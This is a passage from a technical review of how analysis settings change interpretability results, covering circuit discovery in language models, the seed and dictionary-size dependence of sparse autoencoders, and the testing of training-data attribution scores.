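| Combine examples | none | mean or median |
| Select connections | none | number kept, or cutoff |

The random seed used to sample examples is an arbitrary setting. It is less clear whether the choice between exact patching, edge attribution patching (EAP) and EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) is also arbitrary. All three are meant to measure the effect of patching, so when they disagree, at least one is wrong. However, using more interpolation steps does not always make the EAP-IG estimate match the exact value.

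### Early evidence on corruption and faithfulness

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared two ways of corrupting a prompt. One adds strong random noise to the model's internal representation of the key words, and the other swaps those words for similar ones, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". When GPT-2 XL recalled facts, noise produced a clear peak of importance around layer 16, while swapping words produced a peak two to five times lower. On the indirect object identification (IOI) task, the two methods picked out different attention heads under every output measure.

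Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal workings. One head in the first layer, which earlier work had shown to help with IOI, appeared to harm performance under noise but not under word swaps. They recommend swapping words and measuring the logit difference rather than probability, which can miss components that make the right answer less likely. If the corrupted prompt has reduced the answer's probability to 0.01, such a component can lower it by at most another 0.01.

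A circuit's measured faithfulness also depends on how it is tested. Researchers replace the activations outside the circuit and check how much of the model's behaviour remains. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices in this replacement, including which value to insert and whether to replace whole components or single connections. The best-known circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), which Wang and colleagues found by hand, originally recovered 87% of the logit difference. Other reasonable choices gave the same circuit scores above 100% or below 0%.

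Even the order of averaging affects the result. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 100%, but averaging the two per-prompt percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%.

Miller and colleagues also studied tiny transformers whose weights implement a known program, so they could work out the correct circuit. In one of these, a connection carried only the positions of the characters. Replacing its activation with zero destroys that information, so the connection belongs in the circuit. Replacing it with the activation from another prompt leaves the positions intact, so the connection can be left out. Each circuit is correct for its own kind of replacement, and three discovery algorithms recovered the correct one perfectly once the test used the same kind as the search. The choice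 of replacement therefore helps determine which mechanism the circuit should explain. For indirect object identification (IOI), inserting zeros tests for the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, while inserting averages leaves that mechanism untested.

### Variation from the choice of examples

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard studied variation from data and from settings separately in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. They used GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. The tasks were IOI, subject-verb agreement and Greater-Than, in which the model must produce a later year than the one in the prompt. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index of their connections, and measured each circuit's error as the share of examples on which its answer differed from the full model's.

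When exact patching scores were computed for GPT-2 small one input at a time, a connection's score often had a standard deviation close to half its mean across inputs. These scores involve no approximation, so the variation comes from the inputs. With edge attribution patching (EAP), which approximates the scores, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

A circuit can still be reliable when its connections' scores vary across examples, because averaging reduces the error. With 100 examples, the standard error is 5% of the mean if the standard deviation is half the mean, and 10% if the standard deviation equals the mean. However, if many connections have similar scores, even a small error can move a connection across the cutoff for inclusion in the circuit.

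Méloux and colleagues then drew 100 new datasets from the original examples, with replacement, and ran EAP-IG on each. The average Jaccard index between the resulting circuits was 0.56 over all models and tasks. It falls to 0.50 without GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement, which scored 1.00 and where nearly every configuration they tried gave a circuit of a single connection. Both versions of Llama scored below 0.45 on IOI and Greater-Than.

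Rephrasing the prompts gave a higher average overlap (0.80) than resampling the datasets, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The rephrasing test left out subject-verb agreement, and its circuits had a much lower average error (0.15, compared with 0.44 for the resampled datasets).

### Variation from the settings

To test the effect of the settings, Méloux and colleagues kept the data fixed and compared the circuits from seven configurations with the median circuit among them. The table gives three of the lowest overlaps. The number of shared connections can be calculated from the overlap index and the circuit sizes.

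| Model and task | Main difference in settings | Connections | Shared | Jaccard index | Circuit errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Instruct, Greater-Than | sum or median; average or corrupted activation | 28 and 10 | 3 | 0.086 | 0.19 and 0.20 |
| Llama-Instruct, IOI | EAP-IG or gradients at the two ends | 6 and 9 | 1 | 0.071 | 0.69 and 0.69 |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | EAP-IG path through inputs or activations | 20 and 5 | 1 | 0.042 | 0.11 and 0.10 |

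At a larger scale, two circuits of 200 connections that share 32 would have an index of 32/368, or about 0.087.

The two circuits in each pair were about equally faithful to the full model. Both circuits for IOI in Llama were poor, giving a different answer from the model on 69% of examples, so the differences between them do not show that one behaviour has two good explanations. The GPT-2 circuits are better evidence of this, since both matched the model on about 90% of examples and they shared only one connection.

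The errors in the table also depend on how the tester replaces activations. Two of the seven configurations found the same six connections for IOI in Llama-Instruct, but their reported errors were 0.69 and 0.82, probably because the tests replaced activations in the rest of the network differently.

The index can also be low because the circuits differ in size. For IOI in the base version of Llama, one configuration kept 7 connections and another kept 448, including those 7, so the index was only 0.016. The circuits found for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small had more in common than a low index would lead one to expect. Across 330 circuits from varied settings, only 464 of the 32,491 connections appeared at all, and seven appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

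*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) reports a much larger test on one model and task, GPT-2 small on IOI. Mahale fixed the analysis plan in advance and crossed seven choices, including the scoring method, replacement value, output measure and seed. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median overlap between pairs of circuits was 4%.

Differences in circuit size explain much of this figure. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections, and in about 47% of the pairs one circuit was at least 25 times as large as the other. Two such circuits can overlap by at most 4%, even if the larger contains all of the smaller.

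Mahale also converted each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act, such as "the behaviour depends on a few components in late layers". The statements differed in 73% of circuit pairs. Fixing the output measure lowered this to 59%, while fixing the seed, which selects the prompts, hardly changed it. When the statements named only the layers and the paired circuits were of equal size, 27% of pairs still disagreed, compared with 38% for random circuits. The 27% figure is the most informative because it shows that settings can change even a simple conclusion about where a behaviour takes place when the circuits are the same size.

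### Different phrasings, different circuits

Some of the variation may come from the model. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that posed the same task in different sentence templates. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Circuits also depended on the template in the IOI and Greater-Than tasks and in a second model, Pythia-160M.

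If the model handles each template differently, a circuit averaged over several templates is a mixture whose contents depend on how many examples of each template the researcher included. The overlap of 0.80 under rephrasing is compatible with this, because a mixed dataset can keep giving similar averages even if each template uses its own connections.

Behavioural evidence suggests that some of these differences are real. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested circuits across variants of an entity-binding task, in which a version of Qwen2.5-7B had to keep track of what belongs to what. On one variant, that variant's own circuit had a faithfulness of 93%, while the circuit from another variant reached only 39%. In one case reported by Wu and colleagues, patching a circuit from one sentence was meant to encourage plural verbs in another but encouraged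 singular verbs instead.

Méloux and colleagues changed the settings while keeping the model and the data fixed, so differences between templates cannot explain all the variation they found. But the mix of templates in the data can affect how much a setting matters. A connection that matters for only one template may have a large mean score and a median score of zero, so switching from mean to median can remove that template's circuit from the result. Repeating the comparison of settings within a single template would show how much disagreement remains.

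### A score that reduces resampling variation

Wu and colleagues also propose a new scoring method, conductance-based EAP (CEAP). Let gₖ be the gradient with respect to a connection's activation at step k between the corrupted and clean inputs, and aₖ the activation at that step. The two scores are

EAP-IG = Σₖ gₖ · (a_K − a₀)/K

CEAP = Σₖ gₖ · (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ)

EAP-IG gives every gradient the same weight, while CEAP weights each one by how far the activation moves during that step. Suppose the input x moves from 0 to 1. One connection carries a = x² and adds a² to the output, and another carries b = x and adds 0.8b. Patching the first changes the output by 1, and patching the second changes it by 0.8. With many steps, EAP-IG scores them 0.67 and 0.8, which ranks them in the wrong order, while CEAP scores them 1 and 0.8.

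Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP always ranks connections correctly when the output is a sum of separate branches like these. The theorem does not cover resampling or connections whose effects depend on each other, so the claim of greater stability rests on experiments. For each task, Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 examples from about 10,000 and treated each template separately. Across four models and three tasks, CEAP circuits overlapped with each other at least as much as EAP-IG circuits did, and were comparably faithful. They did not test whether CEAP also makes circuits less sensitive to the output measure, the corruption method or the number of connections kept.

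They attribute extreme faithfulness scores on single prompts to the measure itself. They define unfaithfulness as |1 − Q′/Q|, where Q is how far the full model's output shifts between the corrupted and clean prompts, and Q′ is the same shift for the circuit. If Q is 0.01 and Q′ is 0.21, unfaithfulness is 20, although the two shifts differ by only 0.2. The worst scores in their tests mostly came from prompts with a very small Q. A very poor score on one prompt is therefore weak evidence that the circuit has missed something important.

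### Whether different circuits implement one mechanism

Two circuits can contain different connections and still carry out the same computation, because a network may have several routes for the same information. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this on a copying task in five Pythia models in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They extracted 75 circuits using words grouped into bands by their frequency in the training data. The circuits differed between bands and between repeated extractions within a band. However, connections specific to one band also improved performance on the others, and in all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of circuit performance.

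Swapping internal activations between bands also gave no sign of different computations. As a control, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models to follow two different rules, and their tests did detect the difference. This makes the negative result more convincing, although they did not look for differences at particular word positions or in features inside a component. They changed the data, not the settings, so the result does not show that circuits from different settings are interchangeable.

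Mahale argues that the circuits do not carry out the same computation, because if they did, they should succeed and fail on the same examples. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.015 between their patterns of right and wrong answers.

That evidence is weaker than it seems. The smallest circuits were right on about 51% of examples, and circuits that barely perform the task cannot show that the task has several mechanisms. The largest circuits reached 95% accuracy, so kappa depended mainly on whether their few errors fell on the same examples. Two circuits could share a mechanism but make different errors because they omit different minor connections. Applying Bayat Makou and colleagues' transfer tests to accurate circuits found at different settings would provide more direct evidence.

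For some purposes, a circuit's exact connections matter little. *CircuitSteer* (2026) uses circuits to compute directions that steer a model's behaviour. Resampling the examples gave circuits with overlaps of 0.58 and 0.77 on two tasks, but the steering directions and their effects hardly changed. However, a claim that one particular connection performs a step of the computation requires a stable circuit.

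### What a stability guarantee covers

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a mathematical guarantee. Their procedure deletes each example with probability p, runs a discovery algorithm on the rest, and repeats this many times. A component enters the certified circuit if the algorithm selects it with probability above a threshold τ. If the algorithm excludes it that consistently, the procedure certifies it as outside the circuit, and otherwise it makes no decision. With a stated level of confidence, certified decisions stay the same for any dataset that differs by at most r insertions, deletions or substitutions, where

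r = log(1.5 − τ)/log p, rounded down

With τ = 0.9 and p = 0.9, r is 4. With p = 0.5, r is 0, so the guarantee covers no changes. A useful guarantee therefore requires deleting most of the examples in each run. Even then, it covers only four changes, and drawing a fresh dataset of 1,000 examples would change far more than that.

The guarantee covers changes to the dataset while the discovery algorithm and its settings stay fixed. It no longer applies if the analyst switches from mean to median or chooses another output measure. The procedure also adds two settings, p and τ. Since stability does not establish accuracy, Anani and colleagues tested accuracy separately. On language tasks, their circuits used up to 80% fewer connections with equal or better accuracy.

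*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) scores the connections once, prunes the result with several pairs of thresholds, and keeps the connections that survive every time. The pairs must not simply become stricter in sequence, because the connections that survive all of them would then be the ones that survive the strictest pair. With nine pairs that met this condition, the pruned circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.33 for Gemma-2-2B and 0.35 for Llama-3.2-1B. The connections common to all nine circuits still carried about 81% and 89%, respectively, of the total influence that the scores assigned.

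This core is stable by construction across the nine chosen pairs of thresholds, and Parekh claims no formal guarantee beyond them. All nine versions use the same set of scores, so an error in the scoring step would affect every version. Extending the method to other corruption methods and output measures would require repeating the scoring, which takes far more computation than pruning the same scores again.

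## Sparse autoencoders: seed, dictionary size and sparsity

Circuits consist of attention heads and other components already in the model. These components are hard to interpret individually, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to supply units that are easier to interpret. An SAE learns a large dictionary of directions and approximates each activation vector by combining a few of them. Researchers treat each direction, or latent, as a candidate concept, such as "legal citations". Because the latents are learned, the training settings determine which ones researchers can study.

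### Where the settings enter

An SAE takes an activation h, a list of d numbers from one place in the model, and computes

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder (first line) turns h into m codes, one for each latent, most of them zero. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction, a column of W_dec, by its code and adds up the results. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

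‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · (z₁ + … + z_m)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty that grows with the magnitude of the codes. Most training recipes fix the length of each direction at 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the codes and lengthening the directions, without making the codes sparser.

The seed sets the starting weights, and m is the dictionary size. Sparsity depends on the penalty weight λ or the activation function σ. In a ReLU autoencoder, σ sets negative values to zero, and a larger λ leaves fewer latents active. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the k largest values and needs no penalty, while a JumpReLU autoencoder learns a threshold for each latent.

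The seed is an arbitrary setting. Dictionary size and sparsity are defining settings, and users often choose them by convention. For example, *PHYSSAE* (Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar, 2026), a study of networks that solve physical equations, set the sparsity setting λ to 0.02 because this left about 77 to 141 of 512 latents active, a range in which earlier work had found latents easy to interpret.

### Equal loss with different dictionaries

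Suppose the activations are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 in a plane. Codes cannot be negative, so a dictionary needs four directions (right, up, left and down) to cover the plane with right-angled axes. It reconstructs every activation exactly with at most two active latents, and the codes add up to 4/π, or about 1.27, on average. Rotating all four directions by 45 degrees changes neither the error nor the average penalty, so the two dictionaries have equal loss. Yet each direction in one has a cosine of only 0.71 with its nearest counterpart in the other. The dictionary that training finds depends on the starting weights, and training for longer does not favor either one.

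If all the activations lie on the original axes instead, the first dictionary needs one latent at a time, with a code of 1. The rotated dictionary needs two, with codes that add up to 1.41, so the loss is now lower for the original axes. Different seeds can therefore produce different dictionaries when several sets of directions give equally low loss. This can also happen when one set gives the lowest loss, because training may stop at a local optimum, a solution that small changes cannot improve even though a better one exists. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, attribute seed dependence to the many local optima of this loss.

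*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025), which urges researchers to make SAEs consistent, adapts a theorem about when the dictionary is unique. Two dictionaries that reproduce the data perfectly with k active latents are the same, apart from the order and scale of their directions, if two conditions hold. First, in each dictionary, no two different codes with at most k active latents produce the same activation. Second, the data contain a rich enough variety of codes. The evenly filled plane breaks the first condition.

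The theorem offers little assurance for language models. It guarantees uniqueness for a set of k · C(m, k)² examples, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents out of m. With 16,384 latents and 64 active, the set would need roughly 10³⁶³ examples. Real SAEs also leave some reconstruction error, and the theorem does not guarantee that training will find the unique dictionary when one exists.

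### How many latents recur

Two SAEs can contain the same latents in a different order, so researchers have to match the latents before comparing the SAEs. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same data in the same order. They matched the latents with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, running it once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both runs gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

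Paulo and Belrose found that only 42% of latents were shared between two SAEs trained with different seeds. For an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. When they compared nine SAEs of Pythia, about 35% of the latents in one SAE were missing from all the others. Some of the unshared latents had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its cosine similarity with its match in the other SAE was only 0.10.

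A cosine threshold of 0.7 is lenient because it allows angles of up to 45.6 degrees. Even the decoder directions of the rotated axes in the plane would count as matches. But in the hundreds of dimensions of a real model, unrelated directions rarely have a cosine above 0.2, so a match at 0.7 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Training SAEs from the same seed can also make their latents more similar. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that it used one seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection, so matches between latents from neighbouring layers may partly reflect their shared starting weights.

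In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how often each latent recurs across 96 TopK SAEs trained on layer 7 of GPT-2. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, with 64 active at a time. A latent counted as recurring in another SAE if that SAE contained a latent with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 to it. They call a latent stable if it recurs in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it recurs in at most 5%. On average, a latent recurred in about 75% of the other SAEs, and relatively few latents fell in the middle of the range. This average is not comparable with the 42% for Pythia, because it is based only on decoder similarity and comes from a different model.

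Training on more data at first reduced the share of unstable latents, but the share levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words). More computation therefore does not eliminate the seed's effect, whereas LIME's seed effect fades as it draws more samples. Both studies trained every run on the same data in the same order, so varying the data between runs might increase disagreement.

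### TopK and ReLU autoencoders

On GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between seeds for ReLU autoencoders than for TopK autoencoders, even at the same sparsity. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same, but their results also show that the extra stability has a downside.

| Autoencoder | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
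| ReLU | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

With about 60 active latents, the ReLU autoencoder was much more stable than the TopK one but explained six percentage points less of the variance. Greater stability need not reduce explained variance that much, since JumpReLU with 93 active latents explained as much variance as TopK with 80 and had a third as many unstable latents.

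Song and colleagues reached the opposite ranking. They compared several kinds of SAE on Pythia 160M, each with 16,384 latents, and scored consistency by the average absolute cosine between matched decoder directions. TopK and the closely related BatchTopK scored highest, with TopK at about 0.80. Latents that rarely fire probably explain much of the conflict. In the TopK autoencoders, the average cosine was 0.51 for the rarest latents and 0.96 for the most frequent. The ReLU autoencoders had more rare latents, which lowered their average. Gerasimov and colleagues trained with an extra loss term that revives latents that have stopped firing. Researchers must also choose whether to count collapsed latents, and *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) filters them out.

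Song and colleagues also report a test on artificial data with 16 known directions in eight dimensions. TopK recovered the directions with an average cosine of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for ReLU. However, a random direction in eight dimensions has an average cosine of about 0.68 with the closest of 16 others. One-to-one matching lowers that figure somewhat, so the ReLU autoencoder may have done barely better than chance. The test is strong evidence that TopK can recover a known dictionary under ideal conditions, but weak evidence about how the two compare on a language model.

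### Too few or too many active latents

In another test on artificial data, Song and colleagues varied k while the true number of active directions stayed at eight. The SAE had 40 latents, one for each true direction. Recovery was best at k = 8. It fell sharply at lower k, because the SAE had to merge true directions or leave some out. It fell more gradually at higher k, because the SAE could still represent every true direction but had room for near-duplicates, which could differ between seeds. Song and colleagues therefore advise users who are unsure to set k slightly too high, at about 1.2 to 1.5 times their best estimate.

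The activations in this test had only eight dimensions, so any eight independent directions could reproduce any activation exactly. The uniqueness theorem does not apply in that case, and the peak at k = 8 is only an observation about one artificial dataset.

Real models have no known true number, so Song and colleagues suggest trying several values of k and looking for high consistency between runs. This advice is hard to apply to the GPT-2 results, where the stable share fell steadily and the explained variance rose as k increased from 32 to 80. A user who maximised consistency over this range would choose the smallest k and get the worst reconstruction. Song and colleagues warn that high consistency with poor reconstruction may mean that k is too low, but they give no rule for weighing the two.

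### Latents that split and merge

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a larger dictionary simply adds detail. They used eight SAEs on GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two on Gemma 2 2B. They moved latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error.

Some latents lowered the error, which means they carried information the smaller SAE had missed. These novel latents generally had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every latent in the smaller dictionary. The dictionary of 1,536 latents had 657 novel latents compared with the dictionary of 768, including one for the phrase "make sure". Other latents raised the error because the smaller SAE already represented the same information. Leask and colleagues could still use these by substituting them for their counterparts in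 the smaller SAE.

In a larger SAE, one latent sometimes splits into several. An earlier study found that a latent for base64 text (a way of writing data as letters and digits) became three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. Latents can also merge. A small SAE might have three latents for colours and three for shapes, and represent a blue square with two of them. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length 1, the two codes add up to 2, while a single "blue square" latent needs a code of 1.41. Merging therefore lowers the sparsity penalty, even though it adds no new information about colour or shape.

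To look for mergers in a real dictionary, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with E. In a test with 1,000 latents, a language model given only descriptions of the parts picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time. But the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the listed parts don't fully account for many of the latents.

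Dictionary size also affects agreement between seeds, but not always in the same direction. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between seeds in larger dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues found that increasing the size from 16,384 to 65,536 latents cut the share of unstable latents from 22% to 9% in layer 4 of GPT-2 but raised it from 6% to 47% in layer 7 of Pythia.

Results on artificial data suggest one reason why too large a dictionary can make runs less consistent. When Song and colleagues used 160 latents for 80 true directions, the learned directions matched the true ones with an average cosine of 0.95, but two runs matched each other at only 0.77. Each true direction had several good candidates, and the two runs did not learn the same ones. With 80 latents for 800 true directions, the figures fell to 0.75 and 0.60 because the dictionary was too small for most of the true directions.

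Leask and colleagues call the choice of dictionary size subjective and recommend trying several sizes for the task at hand. This is reasonable for a task with a measurable outcome, such as removing a concept from a model, but it does not help determine whether the model represents "blue square" as one concept or two.

### A useful decomposition or a defect

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a complete list of the features the model really uses. Song and colleagues reply that a decomposition is more useful when its parts are stable. If every run produces new latents, researchers must interpret them again, and any circuit built from them is hard to verify. Song and colleagues want papers to report consistency routinely, and they think better training can largely correct inconsistency. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders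 with Weight Regularization* also tries to improve consistency through training.

The two views differ mainly on whether there is a unique dictionary for training to find. If the data determine a unique dictionary and better training finds it, the improvement is real. But where activations fill a plane evenly, a training method that always returned the same axes would only hide the fact that the choice of axes is arbitrary, as the fixed starting mask does in Meaningful Perturbation. Agreement between runs would not show that the model uses those axes.

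### Unstable latents in a shared subspace

Gerasimov and colleagues argue for a third interpretation, that unstable latents often reflect different choices of axes within a region of activation space that recurs from run to run. They also find that these latents carry little of the signal.

To measure the signal, Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of latents from the reconstruction and checked how much variance it still explained. They also fed the reduced reconstruction back into GPT-2 and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. Stable latents fire on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%, so the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents, which took away more activity in total. Removing the stable latents still did far more damage on both measures.

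The two groups also respond to different kinds of text. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of automatically written explanations of unstable latents and 11.3% of those of stable latents. The word "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. A typical unstable latent responds to words that begin with "Tor", and a typical stable one responds to "no longer" and similar expressions.

The evidence for a shared region is geometric. In samples of equal size, the directions of unstable latents had an effective dimension of 59 to 65% of GPT-2's 768, compared with about 80% for stable latents. The main dimensions of the unstable set in one SAE also accounted well for the unstable sets in others. Subspaces this large would overlap somewhat by chance, since a random subspace of 500 dimensions captures 65% of a random direction's squared length. More specific evidence comes from a linear classifier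 trained to recognise one SAE's unstable latents by their directions. It worked about as well on another SAE, so unstable latents tend to occupy a particular region.

Gerasimov and colleagues then reproduced the effect in artificial data with 100 true directions in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Those 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time, compared with almost every time for the other 80. So crowding directions into a plane is enough to make them unstable, but rotation within the plane cannot be the whole explanation. If four latents were spread evenly around the plane, every direction in it would be within 45 degrees of one of them and would pass the 0.7 test. Some of the learned latents probably pointed partly out of the plane. Gerasimov and colleagues say that their results do not prove that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

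If two SAEs differ only in their axes, a weighted sum of latents from one should be able to replace a latent from the other. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on the image models DINOv2 and SigLIP. For latents without a close match, a fitted sum of all the latents in the second SAE almost never had the same effect on the model's output. Each of the three settings had between 544 and 2,048 such pairs, and the replacement succeeded for at most 11 of them. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because two SAEs can share a subspace but have latents that are active on different parts of the image or with different strengths. Li's SAEs were trained on only 4,000 images, and nobody seems to have run the same test on the unstable latents of GPT-2.

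### Pooled dictionaries

Gerasimov and colleagues also used recurrence to build better dictionaries. They pooled the latents of several SAEs, dropped near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that recurred most often, and trained the resulting SAE briefly, on about 2 million tokens. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents, even when the pool came from a modest number of runs. A dictionary of the least recurrent latents did worse than a randomly initialised SAE given the same brief training.

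On a standard benchmark, the pooled SAE scored slightly higher than an ordinary SAE on automatic interpretation (0.850 against 0.818) and on detecting concepts with a single latent (0.673 against 0.656). It scored slightly lower on two tests of targeted edits. During the brief training, some of its latents moved towards directions that recur less often, which suggests such directions help reconstruction.

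The method requires several training runs to produce one dictionary. It also reduces instability partly by construction, because it selects latents that recur across runs. Building two pooled dictionaries from separate sets of runs and comparing them would directly test whether pooling removes seed dependence.

### Conclusions that survive a new seed

A latent that recurs across many seeds is better evidence about the model than one with a convincing description. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, many latents still received high automatic interpretation scores, but almost none recurred across seeds. Of the two measures, only recurrence distinguished the trained model from the random one. Matched latents with similar directions also tend to have similar descriptions. Song and colleagues had a language model rate the similarity of the descriptions from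 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3, while the least similar pairs averaged 1.7.

Two latents with similar directions can affect the model's output differently. Li removed a latent from the model's activations, separately removed the matching latent found by another seed's SAE, and compared the changes in the output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first. In the three settings, 12%, 41% and 70% of matched pairs passed, compared with almost none in control tests. In the setting with the lowest pass rate, 208 of 512 pairs failed even though both their encoder and decoder cosines exceeded 0.7.

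Li's formula for the difference at the layer where the removal happens explains why. The difference is 1 + r² − 2rcρ, where c is the cosine of the two directions, ρ the similarity of the latents' activity across the image parts, and r the ratio of their strengths. Even with perfectly matched activity and the strength ratio that minimises the difference, a cosine of 0.71 gives 0.5, twice the limit. Meeting the limit at that layer requires a cosine of at least 0.87. Researchers who want to transfer an edit from one SAE to another therefore need a much closer match than the usual threshold requires, or need to test the edit directly.

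A latent that appears with only one training seed can still be useful. If removing it reliably changes the model's behaviour on new inputs, that result holds for that latent even if other seeds don't produce it. The seed matters more for claims based on the whole dictionary, such as how many concepts a model has or whether it represents a concept as a single unit.

Claims that a model lacks a feature are the least secure. A latent that appears in 5% of runs has only a 40% chance of appearing at least once in ten new runs, so failing to find a latent for deception in one dictionary is weak evidence that the model does not represent deception. This is a problem for researchers who have hoped to list all of a model's features and so verify, for instance, that it will never lie.

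## Training-data attribution: settings that can be checked by retraining

Training-data attribution methods score training examples instead of input features. Developers use them to find mislabelled examples and to select data, and researchers have also proposed using the scores to pay copyright holders. These methods have settings too, but they allow a test that most explanation methods lack. A developer can train the model again without an example, see what changes, and compare settings by how well the scores predict that change. The removed example needs no replacement, whereas removing a pixel requires choosing a colour to put in its place, and removing a connection from a circuit requires choosing a replacement activation.

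### The linear datamodeling score

The most direct test removes one example, retrains the model and records the change in output. But a single example often has an effect smaller than the random variation between training runs. *TRAK* (2023) introduced a test that removes many examples at once, the linear datamodeling score (LDS). For one test example x, it works as follows:

1. Draw random subsets A₁, …, A_s of the training data, typically containing half the examples each.
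2. Train a model on each subset and record its output on x, such as the log-odds it gives the correct class.
3. Predict each output by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in that subset.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual outputs.

Suppose four training examples have scores of 5, 3, 1 and −2, in that order.

| Training subset | Sum of scores | Actual output |
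|---|---|---|
| first and second | 8 | 2.0 |
| second and third | 4 | 1.2 |
| first and fourth | 3 | 1.5 |
| third and fourth | −1 | 0.3 |

The sums put the two middle subsets in the wrong order, so the LDS is 0.8. Researchers usually average the LDS over many test examples.

Because the LDS is computed by adding up individual scores, it cannot fully reflect a method's ability to detect that examples work together. Suppose a model answers correctly only if it has seen at least one of two examples about cats and at least one of two about dogs. Of the six possible pairs of examples, the four that combine a cat example with a dog example succeed, and the other two fail. No set of individual scores can give all four successful pairs higher sums than both failing pairs, because the average sum is the same for both groups. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) adds that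 a rank correlation does not measure whether predicted changes have the right size.

Random variation between training runs also lowers the LDS. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) shows that this variation reduces the Pearson correlation by a factor of √(1 + v/R). R is the number of models trained on each subset, and v is the variance between runs on the same subset divided by the variance between subsets. The last two columns are calculated with this formula, using the paper's median estimates of v.

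| Model and data | v | Highest possible correlation, R = 1 | Highest possible correlation, R = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 (images) | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| BERT, QNLI (question answering) | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 (text) | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

Even perfect scores could have mediocre correlations on CIFAR-10. For any one test example, the noise shrinks the correlations for all settings by the same factor, so the settings keep their ranking but the differences between them are harder to detect.

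Vary and colleagues estimated the noise from as few as two runs per subset and corrected for it. This matched the accuracy of the usual five-run score with two to five times fewer retrainings. They also corrected the bias from using few subsets, and on CIFAR-10 the corrected score was as accurate with 32 subsets as the ordinary one with 96.

### How damping changes the scores

Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought to deep learning in 2017, estimate without retraining the effect of removing a training example. Suppose training has found the weights θ that minimise the average loss over n examples, so the average gradient is zero. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes its curvature, and let g be the gradient of the loss on one training example.

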